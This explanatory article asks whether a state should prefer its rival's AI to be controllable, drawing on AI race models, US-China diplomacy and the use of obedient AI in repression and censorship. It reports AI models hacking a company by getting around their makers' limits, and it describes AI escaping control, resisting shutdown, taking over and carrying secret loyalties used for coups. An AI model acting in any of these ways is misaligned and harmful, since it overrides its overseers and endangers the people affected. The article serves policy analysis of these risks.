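# Whether a rival state's controllable AI is preferable to its uncontrollable AI

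## What it means for a rival's AI to be controllable or uncontrollable

A rival state's AI is controllable if it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whether their intentions are good or bad. It is uncontrollable if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct or stop. A hostile government could use a controllable AI to attack its neighbours or dominate its own population, while an uncontrollable AI could do damage that no government wanted, including the rival's.

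The question comes up when a state considers sharing its AI safety research with a competitor. Most of the literature treats the United States as the state with research to share and China as the rival. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is the hostile government with controllable AI. The comparison has the same structure for any two states that distrust each other.

### Alignment, obedience and good values

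Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They train a model on large amounts of data, reward some outputs over others, and test the result. Training can produce a system that does what its makers wanted in every test but something else in a situation the tests did not cover, and researchers call such a system misaligned.

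Some writers use "alignment" in a wider sense that includes good values. In the narrow sense, which is the one that matters for rival states, an AI that helps a secret police force find dissidents is aligned if the secret police built it for that purpose. An AI can therefore be obedient without having good values, or the reverse. One might faithfully carry out a cruel government's orders. Another might have decent values and refuse an order to cut the power to a foreign city's hospitals, in which case the people of that city would be better off than if the rival's AI were obedient.

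There is little reason to expect an uncontrollable AI to turn out benign by accident. When training fails to produce the aims its makers intended, nothing in the failure steers the system towards better ones. A government building a weapon is also unlikely to train it to refuse orders. So although "uncontrollable" by definition includes a benign AI that disobeys its makers, the discussion mostly concerns systems whose unintended aims are indifferent or hostile to people.

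It also matters whom an AI obeys. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face tried to use American AI models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the attempt, so it turned to a Chinese model. The American models were following their makers' restrictions against the user's wishes. With a rival state's AI, the people in charge are that state's government, or a company that does what the government tells it.

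### The example of a power grid

Suppose a rival's AI can disable another country's power grid by breaking into the computers that run it and switching off the supply to whole regions. The AI has the same technical ability whether or not it is controllable. Controllability affects how closely what happens to the grid follows the rival government's orders.

| What the rival government does | Controllable AI | Uncontrollable AI |
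|---|---|---|
| Orders an attack | The grid goes down | The grid may go down, or the AI may ignore the order |
| Gives no order | The grid stays up | The AI may attack anyway, if a blackout serves its own aims |
| Orders the attack to stop | The attack stops | The attack may continue |

A government with the controllable AI can choose when the blackout happens, confine it to one region, call it off in exchange for a concession, or decide never to cause it. If the AI is uncontrollable, the government can still make threats, but it cannot be sure of carrying them out, and it cannot promise that there will be no blackout. The AI might cause one that nobody ordered, either to hinder people trying to shut it down or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, such as getting more computing power.

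Real systems fall between controllable and uncontrollable. The models that broke into Hugging Face had got around the limits OpenAI had set, which is a failure of alignment. But OpenAI could still retrain the models and switch them off, so the episode was not a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. A system can also move from one category to the other. It may follow orders while its makers can correct it and stop following them once they cannot, so a government could believe for years that it had a controllable AI and be wrong.

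### Why sharing research raises the question

The means to prevent an AI from launching an unordered attack and the means to make it carry out an ordered one largely come from the same research. This creates a dilemma for a state that wants to give its rival only the first. To keep an AI from attacking a grid on its own initiative, its makers need to be able to give it the aims they choose, check that it has them, and correct it when it does not. A government with those abilities can also order the attack and count on the AI to carry it out. Sharing the research therefore moves the rival from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one in every row, including the row in which the government orders the attack.

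Alignment research might give a rival more than an obedient AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also make a model perform better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. They add that a safety advance can make a system more fit for deployment, which is probably the larger effect in the case of the grid. A general staff that thinks its AI might attack the wrong country, or keep attacking after a ceasefire, has a good reason to leave it switched off, and alignment research would remove that reason.

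In the early 1960s the United States helped the Soviet Union, its rival, control its own weapons by sharing basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to both sides seeing a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and to the early devices being simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. In the terms used here, the United States preferred that Soviet warheads be controllable, even though they were aimed at American cities.

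The precedent of the warhead locks applies only partly to AI. A lock does not add to a warhead's explosive power or range, and the Soviet Union could already fire its missiles without one. Alignment research might make a government willing to use an AI that it would otherwise not dare to use, and might also improve the AI, so the case against sharing is stronger than it was for the locks. The case for sharing is also stronger, because an unauthorised nuclear explosion is a single event, whereas an AI that escapes its makers could go on acting.

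Governments also do not always decide whether research is shared. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. Americans working without foreign co-authors still write most AI safety papers. A government can decide whether to share unpublished research and whether to help a rival apply published work.

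### The two positions

Some people fear obedient AI in the hands of a hostile government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to conquer the world and control their own populations completely. On this view, a rival that can take down the grid and keep it down until its victim gives in is worse than a rival that is afraid to switch on an AI it can't control. Helping the second rival with alignment would give it the control it lacks. People who hold this view also take the risk from misaligned AI seriously. Aschenbrenner thinks that the dangers are greatest in a tight race and that every month of lead matters for safety too, so he sees staying ahead as the answer to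 both problems.

The other position holds that any powerful misaligned AI endangers everyone, whoever built it. An AI that causes a blackout abroad in pursuit of its own goals has no particular reason to spare the grid of the country that built it. The most extreme case is AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting power over humanity against humanity's will. The rival government would then lose as much as its enemies. On this view, a state should want even a hostile government to be able to stop its own AI.

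Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a milder argument of the same kind for the University of Technology Sydney in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They write that the United States has a security interest in cooperating with China on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its most advanced models or slow its own development. Both countries, they argue, have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. This argument does not depend on AI takeover being likely, but for the same reason it supports less cooperation. A state could accept all of it, set up a way of reporting incidents, and still keep its alignment research to itself.

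The claim that AI harms cross borders does not by itself favour either position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observed before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can be misused to catastrophic effect anywhere. Misuse requires a system that follows a person's instructions, so it is a risk of controllable AI. A blackout that spreads across borders is therefore as much a reason to fear controllable AI as uncontrollable AI.

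### Why the question matters now

The comparison would have little practical use if the rival were many years from having powerful AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The lag is counted from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a performance index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

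The 93-day lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at release. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be longer or shorter. The index also measures how well a model performs tasks, not how reliably it obeys.

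Even so, a gap of a few months changes what a state can achieve by withholding alignment research. If the rival will have powerful AI in any case, the research mainly affects whether that AI is controllable. Its abilities would include those needed for the attack on the grid. In May, the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to soon match the American ones that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades. If a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and even a perfectly obedient model will then obey whoever is running it.

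The United States and China have also resumed talks on AI. They held an official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the two presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York that September. China's commerce ministry described the result as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had held the one in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security,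 Roytburg reports.

Xi was at the White House the same week. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. By the end of the visit, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel would be most useful in the second row of the table, where a government's AI causes a blackout without that government's order. The government could use the channel to say it gave no order, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

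Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also noted that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. It is unclear what the guardrails consist of. The official Chinese record, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention them. According to that record, Xi called on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that it is always under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation. That term may not refer to AI that surpasses people, because the White House had said in September that the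 leaders would use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that day, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described the most definite commitment, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both armed forces kept to this, neither would let an AI decide by itself to attack the other's power grid. But a human could still order the attack, and "human control", a phrase emphasized in the Chinese records, doesn't specify which humans would have control.

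## How to compare the two outcomes, with numbers

A rival's controllable AI and its uncontrollable AI are dangerous in different ways, so comparing them requires a common scale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple one that later models of AI races have built on. It assigns a value of 1 to a team's own success at building a powerful AI, 0 to an AI disaster, and 1 − e to a rival's success, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster.

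Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster that a state would accept to succeed in its rival's place. A project that ends in disaster with probability q and otherwise succeeds is worth 1 − q. This equals the value of the rival's success, 1 − e, when q = e. A state with an enmity of 0.3 would therefore accept a risk of up to 30%.

Enmity can exceed 1. A state with an enmity of 1.2 would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph, even if the disaster killed its own people. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but consider it beyond the scope of their paper.

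### How enmity raises the risk of disaster

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that cuts precautions is therefore more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster.

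μ sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. At μ = 0.5, the most capable team possible loses to the least capable one if the first takes every precaution and the second takes none.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and a working AI of its own is worth e more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

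s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1, since nothing is safer than total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the formula gives a safety of 0.25/e. The risk of disaster is 75% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.5, and zero at e = 0.25. Dreading the rival's success therefore raises the risk of disaster and leaves both teams worse off by their own standards. At e = 1, each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI works a quarter of the time, so each team's expected value is 0.125. If both took every precaution, it would be 0.5.

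Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 0.5:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, so it becomes more reckless when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging projects. But openness may also raise the risk if a state tells its rival how far ahead it is or learns how close behind the rival is. Sharing a technique for controlling AI is safer in this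 respect than exchanging progress reports.

The model can't settle whether to share the technique, however, because it assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper that builds on the model, points out that this follows from giving every team 0 in a disaster. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e to a state, which is at least 0 as long as e is at most 1, so in the model a state always does at least as well if its rival's AI is controllable. The question only becomes difficult if the rival's AI might fail without harming anyone else.

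### When help is worth giving

The following rule allows for that possibility. It is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose a state thinks its rival will keep control of its AI with probability p, and that help with alignment would raise this to p + d. Let R be the value to the state of a rival AI that is under control, U the value of one that is not, and K the cost of any extra strength the help gives the rival. Without help, the state can expect pR + (1 − p)U. With help, it can expect (p + d)R + (1 − p − d)U − K. The difference is d(R − U) − K, so help is worth giving if

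d × (R − U) > K

The original probability p drops out, so a state needs to know only how much its help would change its rival's chance of losing control, not how high that chance is to begin with.

K covers more than a boost to the rival's AI. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation could also expose sensitive information. For example, a joint study of how much AI could harm a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. If two rivals studied how to protect power grids from AI, each might learn where the other's grid was weakest.

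Values for R and U have to come from somewhere, and few people have written theirs down. One who has is a pseudonymous blogger. niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, valued a future led by an international AI consortium at 1, a future in which the United States builds aligned AI first at 0.95, one in which China does so at 0.8, and extinction at 0. For an American government, R is then 0.8. Let the 0.95 stand for a world in which China's AI fails harmlessly and the United States leads, and let g be the chance that the failure destroys everyone. Then

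U = 0.95 × (1 − g)

The preference flips where U equals 0.8, at a g of about 16%. Below that, the United States would rather China's AI were uncontrollable. Above it, the United States would rather it were controllable, and some help may be worth giving. The last column below gives the largest sacrifice worth making for help that raises China's chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points (d = 0.2).

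| Chance that failure destroys everyone (g) | U | R − U | Highest K worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.855 | −0.055 | none |
| 30% | 0.665 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| 60% | 0.380 | 0.420 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.800 | 0.160 |

A loss of 0.027 is about as bad, on this scale, as adding three percentage points to the risk of extinction in a world the United States leads. Even a loss of 0.02 greatly raises the value of g above which helping is worthwhile. With d = 0.2, g must exceed 26%. If the same help raised China's chance of keeping control by only five points, g would have to exceed 58%. Weak help that leaks useful secrets is not worth giving unless the danger to everyone is large.

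The 16% equals the enmity implied by niplav's values. If a state's own success is worth 1, China's success is worth 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, which is an enmity of 0.16. The two numbers match because, when a harmless failure by the rival is as good as one's own success, the rival's success is worth 1 − e and its failure is worth 1 − g, and these are equal when g equals e. Before counting costs, a state should therefore want its rival's AI to be controllable if the chance that a failure destroys everyone is greater than its enmity. A state with an enmity above 1 never should, because that chance cannot exceed 100%.

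Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, and that all states therefore have an incentive to spread solutions to alignment. The first part of their claim follows if g is close to 100% and enmity is below 1. The second part also requires K to be small, which they do not discuss. The size of g depends on how far the damage from a rival's uncontrollable AI would spread. For an AI that could black out a region but not threaten humanity, g might be close to zero, and their claim would fail.

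The 16% threshold also depends on two simplifications. The first is that any failure short of extinction is harmless. If such failures, such as blackouts, made the outcome worse for the United States by 0.1 on average, the threshold would fall to about 6%. The second is the use of niplav's 0.8 for R, which describes a world in which China builds the decisive AI first. If both countries had controllable AI and neither dominated, R might be higher, which would also lower the threshold. Rating permanent rule by a rival regime as worse than 0.8 would raise it, to 47% at R = 0.5.

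### Where the values come from

niplav published the estimate in July 2024 to answer a different question, whether the United States should race China to build transformative AI or stay out. The method was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. The inputs were guesses, and niplav presented them as such:

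| Who builds transformative AI first | Average chance of existential catastrophe | Average value if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, with the United States staying out | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1 |

Racing came out at 0.754 and not racing at 0.722, which surprised niplav, who had expected the opposite. The page first prints the result for racing under the variable name for not racing, but a later comparison shows which result is which.

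The gap between the results is small enough that raising the value of leaving China to build AI alone from 0.85 to 0.89 would reverse their order. The American lead also has surprisingly little effect in the simulation. Multiplying out the table gives 0.855 for an American victory and 0.64 for a Chinese one, so an average of 0.754 means that the United States won only about 53% of the simulated races. niplav put China about a year behind, but the program drew each country's date separately from a range spanning decades, so the one-year lead made little difference to who won. niplav conceded that this way of comparing the dates was not quite correct.

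niplav also tested a third policy, in which the United States tries to persuade China to join an international consortium. With a 10% chance of success the policy scored 0.748, slightly below racing, and with a 20% chance it scored 0.774. niplav concluded that advocacy beats racing if its chance of success is at least 20%, but the model's break-even point lies at about 13%.

Two other inputs bear on the sharing decision. The first is the chance of catastrophe with China in the lead, which falls from 20% to 15% in the scenario without a race. In that scenario the United States does alignment research and shares the results that favour alignment, but niplav attributes the fall to a less reckless China rather than to the shared research. The second is niplav's uncertainty, which was much greater about a Chinese-led future than about an American-led one. The 0.8 is the average of a distribution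 so wide that a Chinese-led future is worse than extinction (enmity above 1) in about one draw in twenty.

The exercise has become outdated since 2024, as China's best open-weight model now trails by about three months, not a year. Its inputs also did not fully reflect niplav's views at the time, since a footnote gives a personal estimate of about 55% for the catastrophe that the calculation puts at 10%. The exercise usefully shows what such a calculation needs, but its values of 0.8 and 0.95 are one person's judgements.

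### Racing and pausing

A government's enmity towards its rival also affects whether it would stop building a dangerous AI if the rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well. If either state loses control, both get −C. C may exceed 1, since the loss from human extinction could far outweigh any strategic gain. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses has no chance of losing control itself but is less likely to win.

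Depending on W, C, the gap in capability and how uncertain the race is, the two states end up in one of four situations:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states find it in their interest to pause |
| Trust | Each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it does not |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they know it may end in ruin |

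For two equally capable states in a fairly predictable race with W = 1, the paper's formulas give a border between Preemption and Trust at a C of about 1.6. This means a pause that both states observe is stable only if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Neither state would pause while the other raced unless C exceeded about 8.9. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

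Subversion requires a gap between the states. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest and C is 2, the leader does better by pausing even while the laggard races. Racing is also better for the laggard, because it raises its chance of victory from 12% to 38%. A responsible leader may therefore face a rival that is both behind and taking risks, the kind of rival that most needs help with alignment.

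Roussel and colleagues' scale and the 2013 model's convert into each other, though Roussel and colleagues present a C above 1 as a departure from that model. If catastrophe is worth 0 and one's own success is worth 1, a rival's victory is worth 1 − W/(1 + C), so enmity is W/(1 + C). Greater aversion to catastrophe therefore amounts to less enmity. The equally matched states above will both race if enmity is over about 0.39 and both pause if it is below about 0.10. In between, where niplav's 0.16 falls, they need to trust each other in order to pause.

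The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because losing control of AI is now seen as a worse outcome than before. It cites open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how bad governments consider losing control relative to defeat, and that ratio determines which of the four situations applies.

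The model also shows a weakness in the sharing rule, which takes the rival's behaviour as given. Suppose help halved the rival's 15% risk without slowing it down. With the same equally matched states and W = 1, the rival would then agree to a mutual pause only if C were above about 4.2, up from 1.6, because racing would be safer and therefore more attractive. A state that wants a pause would have to count this effect as part of K.

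### "Better dead than Red"

In both the 2013 model and that of Roussel and colleagues, a rival's victory is at most as bad as a catastrophe. During the Cold War, some people thought a rival's victory would be worse, or at least said so. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

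During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Gallup asked people in Britain whether they would rather be Red than dead. According to Time, which called the question loaded, 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. In the United States, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on Cold War civil defence, a poll that year found that 82% preferred nuclear war to communism. The exhibit does not give the wording of the question, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large for two publics facing the Soviet Union in the same crisis, so hostility to a rival depends on who is judging as well as on what the rival is like.

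Choosing nuclear war does not prove an enmity above 1. A person might choose it in the hope of surviving or winning, though only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Humanity could also recover from a nuclear war but not from extinction, so a person who preferred war to Soviet rule in 1961 would not necessarily prefer extinction by AI to Chinese or American rule.

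A government could take the gamble Hendrycks and colleagues describe with far less hatred than that. An enmity of 0.1 is enough for it to accept a 10% risk. On niplav's values, the United States would accept a risk of up to 16%.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the first test of an atomic bomb. After Germany's defeat, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. By then the German bomb programme was no longer a rival, and such a low limit would make little sense to a government that believed it was about to lose a race. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for AI risk to stay near Compton's figure, which they expect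 will require coordination between states.

### What the models leave out

Some models treat defeat and AI catastrophe as equally bad. Aarne and Petrie (2025) do this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which analyses agreements that special hardware in AI chips would verify. They give a state 1 for keeping an agreement, up to 1.5 for winning a race, and 0 for either losing it or suffering a catastrophe. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state has a reason to break the agreement only if cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning.

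Aarne and Petrie call the assumption unrealistic, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, and note that correcting it could make cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.5, for instance, a 61% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the 2013 model, a milder view of defeat makes everyone safer because the states are already racing, and a state that can live with losing has less reason to cut corners. If a state is keeping an agreement, however, the same view gives it less to fear from the race that would follow if it cheated. The effect of lower enmity on the risk of disaster therefore depends on whether the rivals have an agreement to break.

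Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, does separate defeat from catastrophe, and reaches a bleaker conclusion than Roussel and colleagues. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy its AI gains almost everything and the other gets about 0, but if the AI fails, both lose the same amount D. Each state faces the same chance of losing D whether it deploys first or its rival does, so D cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous catastrophe deters neither state from deploying. The conclusions differ because of different assumptions about what waiting achieves. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause makes a state's own AI safe and that the rival may pause too, while Tan assumes a race in which the rival will deploy in any case.

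In Tan's model, sharing alignment research with a rival can also reduce a state's own pressure to rush its AI, an effect the simple rule misses. A state that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. Suppose those chances are 90% and 80%, as in niplav's table, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. The premium then equals the value of victory. Help that raised the rival's chance of safety to 85% would halve the premium, provided the helping state believed the help had worked.

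Single-round models also leave out time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause during which both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to overtake the other. Gan values survival separately from strategic control, which lets a state fear catastrophe and defeat to different degrees. In the worked example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. It holds for 25.5 months if both countries also do matching, verifiable amounts of safety research, which makes cooperation worth more to each and cheating worth less. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries. The 25.5-month figure also assumes that both sides do the research under inspection, which demands more than one state handing over its results.

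Dividing the future into success and disaster also makes R look safer than it is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five catastrophic risks from advanced AI and argues that solving alignment removes only one, takeover by a misaligned system. The others include catastrophic misuse of an aligned AI and gradual takeover by aligned systems. A rival that keeps control of its AI could therefore still cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, and R should include that chance. If the chance were 10% and niplav's 0.8 did not already include it, R would drop to 0.72 and the flip would move from 16% to 24%.

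Finally, all of these numbers depend on whose values are used. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational player, although a ruling party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. A leader who expects to lose power, or worse, if the rival wins may have an enmity close to 1 while most citizens have a much lower one. Chinese leaders have their own value for an American victory, and a country with no advanced AI of its own may see little difference between an American victory and a Chinese one. The same R cannot apply to all of them, and a government that uses its own values to predict its rival's response will probably get it wrong.

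## What obedient AI gives a rival government

In the sharing rule, R is the value to a state of a rival's controlled AI. It depends on what the rival government can do with AI that follows orders. Much of that has little to do with how intelligent the AI is. Rulers have always had to rely on people, who can refuse an order, leak it or change sides.

### Workers, enforcers and informants

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the AI risk forum LessWrong, lists three ways dictators have depended on the people they rule. They need workers to produce wealth. They need police and soldiers, who have families, communities and moral limits. They also need informants, but watching a whole population takes more people than a ruler can trust.

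In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even willing enforcers cost money. China's zero-COVID policy needed huge numbers of people to test and confine everyone else, and Beijing dropped it in December 2022, after street protests and heavy spending by local governments.

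A government with obedient AI could do without many of these people. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined AI systems that assess every citizen for signs of dissent, and robot police and soldiers that answer to a single leader and never rebel. *2028* (2026), an essay by the AI company Anthropic on the competition between the United States and China, similarly argues that the need for human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. The essay cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

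Some of these jobs require much more obedience than others. Software that flags suspicious messages is useful to a secret police force even if it is often wrong, because officers can check what it flags. An AI that runs a factory has to be more dependable, but its mistakes mostly cost money. Armed robots would face untested situations and opponents trying to trick them, and a bad enough failure could turn them against the ruler. A dictator who replaced the army with AI that might not obey would still risk mutiny. Aschenbrenner's perfectly obedient army would therefore require a solution to alignment.

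It also depends on having many robots. Until machines can run power stations and chip factories by themselves, the staff could still bring down a regime by refusing to work.

### Whom the AI obeys

The person giving the orders might be a head of state, a party committee, a general or the director of an AI company. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the possibilities in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed collaborators, and any of them could refuse or give the plot away. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could make collaborators unnecessary:

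- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- The leader of an AI project trains systems with a secret loyalty. They pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few officials keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use its skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design until nobody can stop them.

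An AI with a secret loyalty complicates the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable AI. It does what its maker intends, but the government that deployed it can't correct it. The government would experience this as a loss of control, even though a person controlled the AI throughout.

China's government has gone a long way towards ruling out a coup by a company. *Red Lines* (2026), by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a 2017 law that obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services, and rules on generative AI that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request from the party. In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger Tetraspace expects any authoritarian ruler who understands what advanced AI can do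 to prevent such a coup. The ruler could use the police and the army to take over an AI project, and would then have the AI aligned to himself.

American companies have more room to disagree with their government. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic clashed in early 2026, partly over how to handle the reliability and alignment of military AI, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security. Such disputes make it harder for Beijing to know whom American AI would obey in a crisis.

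A ruling party has its own reasons to worry about obedient AI, because a committee can remove a reckless leader only as long as the guards obey the committee. A leader with a personal army of machines would not need the party. One commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* suggested that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty among its own members, and might find that AI does this better than people. The officials under this supervision would include those who could otherwise restrain the leader.

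Alignment research does not determine which of these people gains power. The same training could make an AI follow one man's wishes, or a written rule that two separate officials must approve any use of force. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties, and a state that shared good methods for doing so would help the rival government catch a disloyal general or company. This would make a coup in the rival state less likely, which neighbours who fear chaos there would welcome but those who hope the regime will fall would not.

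### Alignment techniques as tools of censorship

Of the ways obedient AI can serve a government, censorship has the most evidence. Ball and Hackemann (2026) collect much of it in a position paper, where they argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Alignment methods do not determine whose intentions a model follows.

All alignment suppresses some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell abuse from ordinary moderation. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. They leave hard cases such as hate speech open, because societies disagree about where free speech ends.

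Developers can shape a model at three stages, and each offers something to a censor:

| Stage | Normal use | Use in censorship | Effort | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remove adult or low-quality text | Keep an event or idea out of the model's knowledge | Very high computing power, high expertise | Fundamental |
| Alignment after training | Reward helpful answers, teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Reward the official view, teach the model to refuse political questions | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
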